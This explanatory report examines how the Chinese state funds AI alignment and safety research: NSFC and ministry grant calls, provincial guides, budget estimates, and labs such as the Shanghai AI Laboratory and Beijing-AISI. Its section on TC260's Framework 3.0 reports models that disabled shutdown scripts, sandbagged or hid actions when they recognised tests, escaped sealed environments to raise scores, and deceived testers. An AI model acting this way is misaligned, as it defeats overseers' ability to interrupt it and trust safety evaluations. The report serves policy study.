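# Chinese state funding for AI alignment research and the state laboratories that work on AI safety

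## How China funds AI research and what it means by AI safety

The Chinese state funds research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe, including research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. The money comes from the central government, provinces and cities, and reaches researchers as grants for named projects or as the running budgets of laboratories that governments founded. There is no official figure for alignment spending, and one would be hard to compute because Chinese officials file the subject under a much wider heading, *anquan* (安全), which also covers cybersecurity and the policing of what AI systems write about politics. Anyone who wants an estimate has to decide what to count, then work from grant calls, institutional records, published papers and company disclosures.

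### Alignment and frontier AI safety

Engineers train modern AI models on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and the models can pick up habits that nobody wanted. For example, a shopkeeper who asks a chatbot whether a business plan will work wants an honest opinion. But if the developer trained the chatbot on users' ratings, and users rated praise above criticism, it may praise a hopeless plan. Alignment research looks for training methods that close this gap between what developers reward and what people intend, and for tests that reveal any gap that remains.

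Frontier AI safety is research on severe risks from the most capable models. For example, before releasing a chatbot, a developer may check whether it would guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. The field covers such misuse as well as loss of human control, where a model acts against instructions and people cannot stop it. Alignment is part of frontier AI safety because people could lose control of a capable model that has the wrong goals.

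Chinese researchers study both the misuse of AI and the loss of human control over it. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that tracks the field, gives examples: making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, measuring how far models could help someone misuse biology or chemistry, and testing models for signs of power-seeking. A year later, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institution that builds models and studies their safety, published a framework for managing severe risks. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* lists the risks the framework covers, most of which would be familiar to Western developers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that runs without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

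### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security" depending on the context, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, pointed out, and English readers often cannot tell which one a Chinese official meant. According to the Chinese news outlet Sixth Tone, AI safety is about human control over AI, while AI security is about matters such as content and cyberattacks.

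In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping used the single word *anquan* where the official English translation uses both "safety" and "security". In the English text, Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, he calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions, and describes China's great emphasis on "safety and security". The Chinese text, Xi (2026), *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*, has *anquan* in all three places, and again where Xi objects to countries that stretch the idea of national security. The third English passage also leaves out the point of the Chinese sentence, which is about giving development and *anquan* equal weight.

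Translators have rendered the word *anquan* differently. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, used "Security" in *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), its translation of a white paper from the late 2010s. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the translation newsletter ChinAI, used "Safety/Security" in the title of a newer report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The Chinese original, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), treats AI *anquan* as an extension of network and data *anquan*, but finds it harder to test for and harder to defend.

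Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China*, one of a series of reports under that name, counts protection against broadly harmful accidents and misuse as safety. It excludes military weapons and most work on keeping attackers out of AI systems. This distinction suits a study of extreme risks but is too coarse for a study of public funding, because much Chinese research on *anquan* concerns neither extreme risks nor attackers. A study of funding needs to separate three kinds of work.

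**(a) Alignment and frontier safety** is the work described above. Official and semi-official documents use several names for it, including "loss of control" (失控) and "value alignment lapses". The second term appears in the CAICT report that Ding translated, which lists such lapses among the unknown risks of fast-improving models.

**(b) Explainable and robust AI** is older and covers much simpler systems. An AI system is explainable if a person can find out why it gave a particular answer, and robust if it keeps working when its inputs are noisy or someone has tampered with them. For example, a hospital wants to know which part of a scan led a program to report a tumour, and a car's camera should still recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it. Some of this research serves alignment directly, since a way to read a model's internal workings might reveal that the model deceives its users.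 But much of it, such as work on explaining tumour detectors, can be done without asking what goals an AI system has.

**(c) Content control and cybersecurity** covers the filters and training that stop a model from producing text that Chinese law forbids, including some political text, as well as the defence of computer systems against attack. Chinese regulators started with this category. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk based on Concordia AI's research, Kwan Yee Ng said the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI had so far focused on social stability and data security. Whether political control belongs under "safety" is disputed, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the official view are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

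These kinds of work overlap and often share methods. A developer can use the same training technique to make a model refuse a request for a bomb recipe and to make it refuse a question about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Even the word "alignment" doesn't reliably show which kind of work is meant. The most recent official risk list is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards. It warns that false or biased training data can damage a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce illegal information. A grant for research on value alignment could therefore pay for work of kind (a), kind (c) or both. The following sections separate the three kinds where the evidence allows, because the state effort looks large when all three are counted but is much smaller when only alignment and frontier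 safety are included.

### How state money reaches a researcher

The Chinese state funds AI scientists in four main ways. The best known is a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research. A researcher writes a proposal, their university or institute submits it, and other scientists review it. The winners get money for a fixed term, usually three to five years. In most NSFC programmes the researcher chooses the topic, but the foundation also calls for proposals on subjects it selects.

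For the science ministry's major programmes, officials and their expert advisers publish a guide to the problems they want solved, and teams bid for the work, often as consortia of universities, institutes and companies. The projects tend to be bigger than ordinary NSFC grants. The guide is a fair sign of what the state wants, unlike an NSFC grant on a topic the applicant chose.

Provinces and cities also have science funds, with their own priorities and calls for proposals. Ng counted six provincial-level governments that had issued policies on large models or more general AI by 2024, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, the three main centres of the industry. The policies mainly promote development but also include provisions on ethics and safety testing.

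The fourth route is core funding, which a government gives a laboratory for general operations rather than a specific project. The laboratory's leaders decide how much of it goes to safety. Core funding is the hardest to trace because a laboratory's budget may show only one total for all its spending, including alignment research, whereas a competitive grant has a title, a number and a named recipient.

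Researchers acknowledge grants in print, which helps trace state funding, but a grant's title may not reveal what work it pays for. The National Social Science Fund, a separate body that pays for research in fields such as law and politics, supported two articles published in 2025. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su and Jia, 2025) discusses the pitfalls of comparing AI with nuclear technology. Su and Jia work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a public university, and a footnote gives their grant number. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025), from the Central Party School in Beijing, studies how to design safety limits for AI. Its grant is for research on China's legal system for national security, and a search of grant titles for "AI safety" would miss it because the title does not mention AI. Neither article is technical alignment research, but the same mismatch can occur in computer science.

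Funding also differs by type of institution. A state laboratory, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a non-university research body that a national or local government founded and mainly funds. A state-funded university group is a professor's team at a public university, supported by university money and by grants it has to win again every few years. Companies pay for most of their research out of revenue and investors' money, though they can join ministry projects and collect local subsidies. Researchers move between these institutions and write papers together, so a single paper may have support from all three.

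### Policy from 2017 to 2026

The modern policy begins in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also called for AI development to be safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控), the same three adjectives Xi Jinping used in Shanghai nine years later.

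In July 2024 the third plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee that sets long-term direction, called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Ng considered this one of the strongest public signs that the top leadership worried about AI safety. The resolution's official study guide, which Xi co-edited, groups AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters as a matter of public safety and national security, the widest sense of *anquan*. Legislators followed the same logic when they added a clause on AI to the revised Cybersecurity Law, a change Concordia AI reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*.

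The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 came closest to addressing research funding. The organisers of the World AI Conference, the yearly event in Shanghai where China presents its AI policy, released the plan with 13 proposals. According to Concordia AI's summary, it calls for more investment in research on interpretability, transparency and safety. Concordia AI doubted that the plan would have much effect, because the central government had not issued it directly and nobody had assigned an organisation to carry it out.

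Xi attended the same conference in person for the first time in July 2026, Vaid (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. Xi told the audience that AI must stay under human control at all times and, near the end of the Chinese text, that measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. But Arcesati cautioned that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as researchers abroad understand it. The speech contains several concrete pledges, including 5,000 training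 places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but none to fund safety research.

### TC260's Framework 3.0

TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with help from specialist agencies, research institutes and companies. The framework is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), described it as a ruler regulators can use to measure companies.

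Two earlier versions show how the official view of uncontrollable AI has changed. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), published in September 2024, did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, as Reuters recounted in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in machine intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also noted new passages on falling demand for labour and on criminals who adapt open-source models.

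Framework 3.0 treats some of these risks as already present. TC260 warns that a model pursuing a task may break rules, take system permissions without authorisation, deceive testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed passage gives cases, which the committee attributes to industry reports. Some models, told to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or covered up what they had done. Some also broke out of a sealed test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control and interrupt AI. It also threatens the value of safety tests, since a model that can recognise a test can manipulate the results. One cause it names is insufficient "safety alignment" in training, which leaves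 a model without a proper grasp of safety rules. The preface also warns that, in the longer term, AI systems that improve themselves may develop faster than people can foresee or control.

All of this clearly falls under alignment and frontier safety, but the committee's long list of risks also gives a lot of room to the other two kinds of work. It includes opaque algorithms, fragile neural networks, illegal output, stolen data and automated hacking. It also includes export controls, which the committee says certain countries use to cut off supplies of chips and software. An American reader would probably call these controls trade policy, but *anquan* covers them as a safety risk too.

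The framework's statement of principles gives development and *anquan* equal weight, then calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and end point of governance. "First priority" is an old party formula for economic development, and TC260 may not have meant it as a strict ranking, but the committee's practical advice also favours development. It wants regulators to tolerate new technology and let developers experiment in supervised "sandboxes", while acting promptly against dangers to the public, national security or human survival. It also calls for work on common rules for catastrophic risks, but does not treat those risks as a reason to slow development.

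Other state-linked experts have been more willing to rank the risks. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank. The think tank's analysts accepted that people might lose control of a very advanced AI, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely to happen soon.

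## What grant calls and budgets show about state money for alignment

Grant calls are better evidence of a government's commitment to AI safety than speeches, because they come with a set number of projects and a budget. Chinese funders first named alignment in a national call in December 2023. The alignment topics in that call and later ones were worth perhaps 6 million yuan in total, less than US$1 million. Funders have offered much more for explainable AI, but a good part of that money is for work on fusion reactors, drug design and other uses of AI in science.

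### From guide to award

NSFC publishes a guide before anyone can apply for a grant. It issues one every year for its ordinary programmes, and the *National Natural Science Fund Guide to Programs 2023* (2023) calls the guide an important basis for allocating the foundation's money. Special calls have their own guides, which list the research directions, the number of projects NSFC plans to fund, the money for each project and the closing date.

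Almost every applicant needs a host institution (依托单位), a university or institute registered with NSFC that checks its researchers' proposals and supervises any funded work. The applicant picks one of the directions in the guide and proposes a title, a method and a budget. The timetable can be tight. NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"* (2024), a notice to staff at the joint Chinese-American university, is dated 19 November and sets a deadline of 8 December. After peer review, the winners file a project plan and start work.

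The guide shows what NSFC wanted to fund and roughly how much it planned to spend, but not what it actually funded. NSFC may fund fewer projects than planned, or none in a direction that attracted weak proposals. Awards, and the papers that acknowledge them, give some idea of where the money went. The proposal would be the best evidence of how much of a project concerns alignment, but proposals normally stay private.

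The sums in a guide are usually for "direct costs". According to a translator's note to NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023), these cover equipment, running expenses and labour. University overheads are extra, so a grant costs the state somewhat more than the sum listed in the guide.

NSFC also has stricter eligibility rules for special calls than for many ordinary grants. Its *申请规定* (2026), the general application rules for 2026, require only a doctorate or the recommendation of two senior scientists for many ordinary grants, and let people without an employer apply for some of them if a host institution agrees. The explainable AI programme and the special calls that name alignment require applicants to hold a senior academic title, and exclude postdoctoral researchers and students.

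### The explainable AI programme

Of NSFC's schemes, the major research programme on explainable and generalizable AI has the name that sounds closest to safety. A generalizable method also works on problems unlike those in its training data. NSFC set up the programme to address three weaknesses of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI: models break easily, nobody can explain their answers, and they need huge amounts of data. The programme belongs to category (b), explainable and robust AI, not (a) alignment and frontier safety or (c) content control and cybersecurity.

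Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated the guides for 2023 and 2025, the second as NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025). The newest guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), is in Chinese. Multiplying the planned projects by the money for each gives the size of each year's call:

| Guide | Planned projects and direct costs for each | Total |
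|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25–30 at 0.8 million yuan; 6–8 at 3 million | 38–48 million yuan |
| 2025 | about 15 at 0.4 million; about 6 at 3 million; about 3 at 8–12 million | 48–60 million yuan |
| 2026 | about 5 at 2 million; about 4 at 3–5 million | 22–30 million yuan |

Between 2023 and 2025 NSFC moved money from many small projects to a few large ones. In 2026 it dropped the small exploratory grants and roughly halved the total. The small grants would have suited an untested idea about alignment better than the large ones, which require a record of earlier results.

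The topics changed as well. In 2023 NSFC wanted methods to analyse, carry out and defend against two kinds of attack on AI models, and to repair the damage. The attacks use either adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, or backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. NSFC put this work in a direction on privacy-preserving machine learning, next to encryption, so the work falls between kinds (b) and (c). Other directions that year included the theory of robustness and combining neural networks with explicit rules, which NSFC hoped would make the networks easier to explain.

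By 2025 NSFC's list no longer included adversarial examples or backdoors. NSFC had added questions about large language models, such as how they reason in several steps and why their abilities change with size. Its 17 directions also included virtual cells, rare diseases and new alloys, but none covered aligning models with human values.

The results NSFC wants from this programme are mostly about performance, though alignment researchers could use some of the theory, since it is hard to correct a model that nobody understands. One of the larger projects in 2026 is to study the dynamics of training, including sudden jumps in a model's error and the balance between memorising and reasoning. The team must deliver a new design that outperforms the Transformer, the standard design for language models, and advice on tuning large training runs. Seven of the 11 directions that year apply AI to science,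 medicine or engineering, including work on a stellarator (a type of fusion reactor) and on aircraft and rocket engines.

The project closest to safety in the 2026 guide is on "world models", which predict how a scene will develop so that a robot can plan its movements. NSFC wants the team to explore how to estimate uncertainty, plan within risk limits and make safe decisions. The targets are for predictions to break physical constraints, such as those on collisions, no more than 5% of the time, and for robots and other agents to complete at least 85% of their tasks. This is useful robustness research, but a robot could meet both targets while pursuing a goal its owner didn't intend.

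A search for "alignment" (对齐) would still find this guide, because the word appears in a pathology project, where it means matching tissue images with their written diagnoses. The 2023 guide likewise has a research direction on aligning data from different sensors in time and space.

*China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (University of Marburg, 2026) describes a recent NSFC call as part of a long-term effort to build AI into the sciences. The call includes projects on fusion energy and biomanufacturing, and the article describes the individual sums as relatively modest. Its description fits the 2026 guide, most of which is better labelled "AI for science" than "AI safety".

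### The first calls to name alignment

In January 2024, Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* reported Concordia AI's judgement that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, through either NSFC grants or government plans and pilots. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University had by then signed an international call for a third of AI research funding to go to safety. The article mentioned a possible sign of change in a new grant programme that NSFC had announced in December 2023.

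NSFC set out that programme in *"生成式人工智能基础研究"专项项目申请指南* (2023), a guide to grants for basic research on generative AI. It planned to fund six one-year projects at 500,000 yuan each, or 3 million yuan in total. Applicants could choose from six topics: how new abilities emerge in large models, more efficient designs, cheaper training, alignment, automatic evaluation, and models for particular industries. Applications were open for five days in January 2024. NSFC exempted the call from its usual limit on how many projects a scientist can hold, which made it easier for scientists with other projects to apply.

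The alignment direction covers "values and safety alignment strategies" for large models. NSFC asked for methods that follow human value preferences, carry over to new situations and hold up when users try to defeat them. It also asked for stable training and for models that are both harmless and effective. This is alignment research in the ordinary sense, and a team could have used the money to study why a model flatters its users or whether it hides mistakes. But the guide doesn't mention deception, dangerous abilities or loss of control, and it introduces the subject as a problem with the safety of generated content. A method for making a model refuse politically sensitive questions would also have qualified, so the direction belongs to both kinds (a) and (c).

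The direction on evaluation has less to do with safety. NSFC wanted automatic ways to score a model's output on accuracy, usefulness, logic and harmlessness, and on how well the model follows instructions and handles long documents. Only harmlessness is clearly about safety, though a test of accuracy may also catch a model that makes things up.

*The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, nevertheless counted both directions as safety research and described the call as NSFC's first for projects on value alignment. Concordia AI concluded that national science funding had begun to focus more on safety, and listed two other calls. In one, NSFC offered 20 million yuan across 11 directions, one of which covered poisoned training data, backdoors, adversarial examples, and tests of fairness and reliability. That direction is mostly kind (b), and similar calls had come out in 2022 and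 2023. The other, a joint call with the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, offered 2.6 million yuan per project. One of its 19 directions was about large models for synthetic speech, including their value alignment and bias.

Concordia AI also noted that legal scholars had drafted proposals for a national AI law that included tax credits for research or equipment for "safety governance". These credits would mainly help companies, since university laboratories have little profit to tax.

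NSFC's next call to name alignment, in November 2024, was much larger. It offered 35 million yuan for 10 to 15 two-year projects, averaging 2 to 3 million yuan each, according to NYU Shanghai. NSFC listed weak governance and safety frameworks among the problems of Chinese AI research, alongside high costs, scarce data and a lack of breakthroughs. The programme's three main themes were "governance and security", the data science behind AI and new techniques for generative AI.

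Three of the 12 topics fall under that theme, although they appear under a heading about manufacturing in NYU Shanghai's notice, apparently by mistake. The first is how to judge whether people can trust their interactions with intelligent machines, which is closest to kind (b). The second is the theory of "intrinsic security and controllability" in models. Chinese engineers use "intrinsic security" for protection that is built into a system rather than added as a filter around it, and a proposal on this topic could be about hackers or about a model that resists correction. The third combines methods for recognising AI-generated content with methods for aligning it with ethical values. Only the latter methods are alignment. Recognising generated content helps a regulator enforce labelling rules, so it belongs to kind (c).

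The 2024 call was worth more than ten times as much as the one from December 2023, and its projects could run twice as long. This was a real increase over the funding Concordia AI had described. But nine of the 12 topics NSFC offered were on other subjects, such as compressing models to run on small devices.

### The national major programme of 2026

Alignment would gain more from a place in one of the science ministry's bigger programmes. The current one is the national science and technology major programme on next-generation AI. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026), its office's guide to the year's first open projects, covers six tasks and up to 43 projects, each lasting two years.

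Almost all of the projects are about using AI to speed up science. Up to 18 would build AI agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results in fields such as chemistry, crop breeding and high-energy physics. Another 20 would prepare or collect scientific data, and two would develop storage systems and software for supercomputers.

The other three projects come under a heading about safe and trustworthy scientific discovery. Their task's title includes the phrase "mechanism alignment" (机理对齐), which means keeping a model's conclusions consistent with established scientific mechanisms. A chemistry model might, for example, propose an experiment that no laboratory could carry out, or cite a paper that doesn't exist. The teams have to build tools that find such errors, trace them to their source and repair them. The programme office wants the tools to catch at least 90%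 of fake citations and to reduce the average rate of false output in important uses by at least 15%. The teams should also deal with at least ten new types of security risk and with external tools that an attacker has tampered with.

A system that invents citations is not doing what its users intend, so this work is somewhat related to alignment, but the task is about factual reliability and belongs to kind (b) with a little of kind (c). The targets for the 18 agent projects contain even less about safety. Each agent should succeed in at least 95% of its main tasks, attract 30,000 scientific users and contribute to five scientific breakthroughs. The project description mentions constraints on the agents and their "safe operation", but no target covers whether an agent stays within its permissions or stops when a person tells it to. TC260 warned about those failures in Framework 3.0 a few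 months later.

The programme office doesn't state how much the central government will pay. For every yuan the central government provides, a team must bring at least four from other sources, such as local governments and companies. This rule probably favours research that companies may want to buy, such as a tool that detects fake citations, over research that is harder to sell, such as a test of whether models deceive their supervisors.

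According to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), lead researchers and core team members can each take part in at most two projects across this programme and the National Key R&D Program, the ministry's other large scheme. The limit also covers some of NSFC's biggest grants. A professor who uses one of the two places for a safety project can't use it for a scientific agent or a new data platform.

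### Provinces and cities

Local governments were early to mention alignment. By January 2024, some of their measures to promote large models called for research on aligning AI with human intentions, Sixth Tone reported, and Beijing also wanted benchmarks for testing AI safety. Concordia AI thought the local measures might foreshadow national policy, since China often tries a policy in a few places first.

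The measures are statements of intent, and the provincial guides for 2026 give little space to safety. *2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南* (2026), the guide to Hunan province's main research programme, lists the "intrinsic safety" of large models in a single line, together with new network designs, reasoning, machine learning, multi-agent systems and AI for science. The same guide gives a full paragraph of aims and targets to a project on nerve stimulation for chronic pain. An applicant could probably get alignment research accepted under "intrinsic safety", but Hunan's officials have set aside no money for it under that heading.

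Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province next to Shanghai, makes adapting large models to particular industries the first AI task in its *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南* (2026). At the end of a long list of technical aims, the province asks for models that are safe, trustworthy, compliant and controllable. The targets include answers at least 20% more accurate than a general model's and a response time of no more than 50 milliseconds. The word "compliant" suggests kind (c), and nothing in the task requires research on a model's goals.

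### Adding up the sums

Four of the national calls have both a topic on safety and a published sum. NSFC didn't divide the money between topics in advance, so the estimates use the simplest assumption, an equal share for every topic. For the December 2023 call, that means one project of 500,000 yuan on alignment and another on evaluation. For the November 2024 call, 35 million yuan over 12 topics comes to about 2.9 million each. The China Unicom call has a price per project but no published total, so the table includes one project on speech models, which is an assumption. Amounts in the table are in millions of yuan.

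| Call | Safety topics | Kinds of work | All safety topics | Topics that name alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, December 2023 | 2 of 6 | (a), (c) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| NSFC call on attacks and fairness, by May 2024 | 1 of 11 | (b) | 1.8 | 0 |
| NSFC with China Unicom, by May 2024 | 1 of 19 | (a), (b) | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Data science and AI, November 2024 | 3 of 12 | (a), (b), (c) | 8.8 | 2.9 |
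| Total | | | 14.2 | 6.0 |

The lower total of 6 million yuan overstates the funding for alignment, because it includes all the money for the speech project and for the topic that alignment shares with recognising generated content. The funding in the three explainable AI guides from 2023, 2025 and 2026 totals between 108 and 138 million yuan, about twenty times as much.

NSFC's budget for 2026 is 41.86 billion yuan. The topics that name alignment come to about one yuan in every 7,000 of that budget, and all the safety topics to about one in 3,000. NSFC pays for basic research in every natural science, from geology to medicine, so most narrow subjects would have a small share. The calls in the table came out over roughly a year before 2025, so these fractions compare earlier offers with the 2026 budget.

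A fund devoted to alignment is a better comparison. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, has put £27 million into 60 projects. At nine to ten yuan to the pound, that is roughly 250 million yuan, or about forty times the Chinese total for topics that name alignment. The average project receives £450,000, a little over 4 million yuan, compared with 500,000 yuan in NSFC's first alignment call and 2 to 3 million in the call of November 2024. Some of the British money comes from companies and charities, and research costs less in China, but neither difference comes close to explaining the fortyfold gap.

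The Chinese total is incomplete, however. It is based on calls, and NSFC may have awarded more or less than it planned on each topic. It excludes provincial grants and the national major programme, whose office gave no figures for state funding. The largest omission among competitive grants is probably ordinary grants, because researchers can propose alignment projects for them even if no call mentions alignment.

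The funding for *由"心"及"智"* (Jin and Liu, 2025), a Beijing Normal University paper on what psychology can contribute to AI value alignment, gives an idea of how much a search of grant calls can miss. The paper lists support from a national science and technology megaproject, three NSFC grants, a major project of the Beijing city government and an open grant from a state key laboratory. All three NSFC grant numbers begin with 3, the foundation's code for the life sciences, whereas NSFC took applications for both of its special calls on alignment through its information science department. The acknowledgement doesn't show how much of each grant went to alignment, and some of the money may have paid mainly for brain research.

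Concordia AI returned to the subject of safety funding on 15 October 2026, in Brief #30 of *AI Safety in China*. Five days later, EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) still reported a lack of targeted funding figures. Concordia AI's old judgement that the state had made no major investment therefore still fairly describes the grants that name safety, even after the larger call of November 2024. Nearly 500 unlabelled grants of half a million yuan would be needed to match the British fund, although a single large laboratory could also make up the difference from its core funding.

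## Which state laboratories work on safety and how they are funded

The director of a state laboratory can assign staff and computers to alignment without publishing a call for proposals or announcing an award. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done this most visibly, with a safety centre and a programme of connected projects. Beijing has gained a new institute for AI safety since 2024, and the industry ministry's testers have added questions about deception and loss of control. But as of mid-2025, China's official counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and some of the other new bodies are existing groups under new names.

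### What core funding allows

A team testing whether a popular training method makes language models more likely to deceive their users has to train one model with the method and another without it, then repeat the comparison on larger models to see whether the effect grows. With 500,000 yuan for one year, the sum in NSFC's first alignment call, the team would probably be limited to a small model and a short experiment. A laboratory that builds its own models already has the processors and can lend the team some.

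Core funding also pays for permanent staff. Grants in China mostly cover equipment, running costs, students and people hired for the project, while the institution pays its regular scientists. Permanent engineers can maintain safety tests after the doctoral students who built them have graduated. A test needs rewriting when its questions leak into training data, or when it only covers chat and developers release models that can operate a computer.

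The drawback is that a director can end a laboratory's safety work as quietly as it began, by moving its engineers to a new model, whereas NSFC has to publish a new guide when it changes its priorities.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a well-funded state effort, started with a budget of £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. That budget is equivalent to 450 to 500 million yuan a year, about eighty times what NSFC's calls offered for topics that name alignment. A Chinese laboratory with a core budget of 2 billion yuan would have to spend nearly a quarter of it on safety to match the UK institute's starting budget.

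Without figures for targeted funding, it is unclear how much state money any laboratory receives for AI safety work. The best available evidence is indirect: who runs the laboratory, whether it has a safety unit, and what that unit produces.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with the city government's backing. Zhou Bowen is its director and chief scientist. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, described the laboratory's main aims as supporting China's AI industry and making technical breakthroughs. Although safety was not the laboratory's stated focus, the survey recommended it as a partner for safety research because its scientists had built a widely used platform for testing models and published tests of dangerous knowledge and value alignment.

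The laboratory's safety unit is the Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. Its main programme is SafeWork, which Zhou announced at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI listed four parts:

- the risk management framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, and a long technical report that applies it to 18 models;
- research on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check the code that AI agents write;
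- a platform for training safer reasoning models on text and images;
- SafeWork-R1, a model that the laboratory trained to reason about safety before it answers.

Concordia AI is a partner in the first of these, so it isn't a neutral judge of the programme. But the list shows that the centre builds and trains models as well as writing about them. Much of the framework, including its sections on deception and self-replication, is plainly about alignment and frontier safety.

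The idea behind SafeWork dates from a year earlier, when Zhou proposed a "45-degree law" at the 2024 conference. Under this law, a developer's AI should improve in capability and safety at the same rate, following the diagonal on a graph of the two. Zhou also suggested yellow lines, where developers should take warning, and red lines that they should not cross. In July 2026 Xu Jia, a researcher at the laboratory, presented a "maturity model" for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety. A laboratory would struggle to arrange two years of work on one theme, under one director, through one-year grants whose topics the funder picks.

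Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, praised the 45-degree law at the 2025 conference as a leading Chinese example of frontier safety thinking. Such praise probably helps a laboratory director defend safety spending, but SafeWork still has to share computers with projects that serve the laboratory's main purpose.

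### The Beijing institutes

Beijing has several government-backed bodies with similar names. The oldest is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which opened in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry. It develops large models and runs FlagEval, a testing platform that includes some safety tests. Elmgren and Guest found that the academy had done some technical work on extreme risks and that two senior figures, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, had publicly expressed concern. But they thought its most important contribution was bringing people together. The academy's yearly conference had a safety forum in 2023 and 2024, with foreign speakers such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. BAAI also co-hosted the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of gatherings where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint warnings.

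This work has become harder since the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Singer and colleagues warned that the listing could also hamper contact with other Chinese safety bodies. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is the only one of the Beijing institutes founded specifically for safety. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. He has briefed the UN Security Council on the possibility of advanced AI leading to human extinction. The institute emerged in the second half of 2024, while several groups were competing to become China's national safety institute. Singer and colleagues described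 it as a safety institute for the city of Beijing, which ranks as a province, and wrote that it appears to run safety tests on Chinese models.

More recently the institute has worked on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions the institute's security audit tool for OpenClaw, an agent that spread through China in early 2026 and alarmed the cybersecurity authorities. The tool is useful for cybersecurity, kind (c), but an auditor could use it without studying an agent's goals. Zeng also chaired the launch of an international research network on AI development and governance with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, according to Liu Chao Lab (2025), a group at Beijing Normal University.

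The city has also set up a Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment. "Superalignment" means aligning systems that are more capable than the people supervising them, so this laboratory's name is the most explicit commitment to alignment among the names of the Chinese state bodies described here. The *Laboratory Profile* from its Liu Chao Lab gives the purpose as effective oversight and risk control for frontier models and superintelligence, with demonstrations on frontier models.

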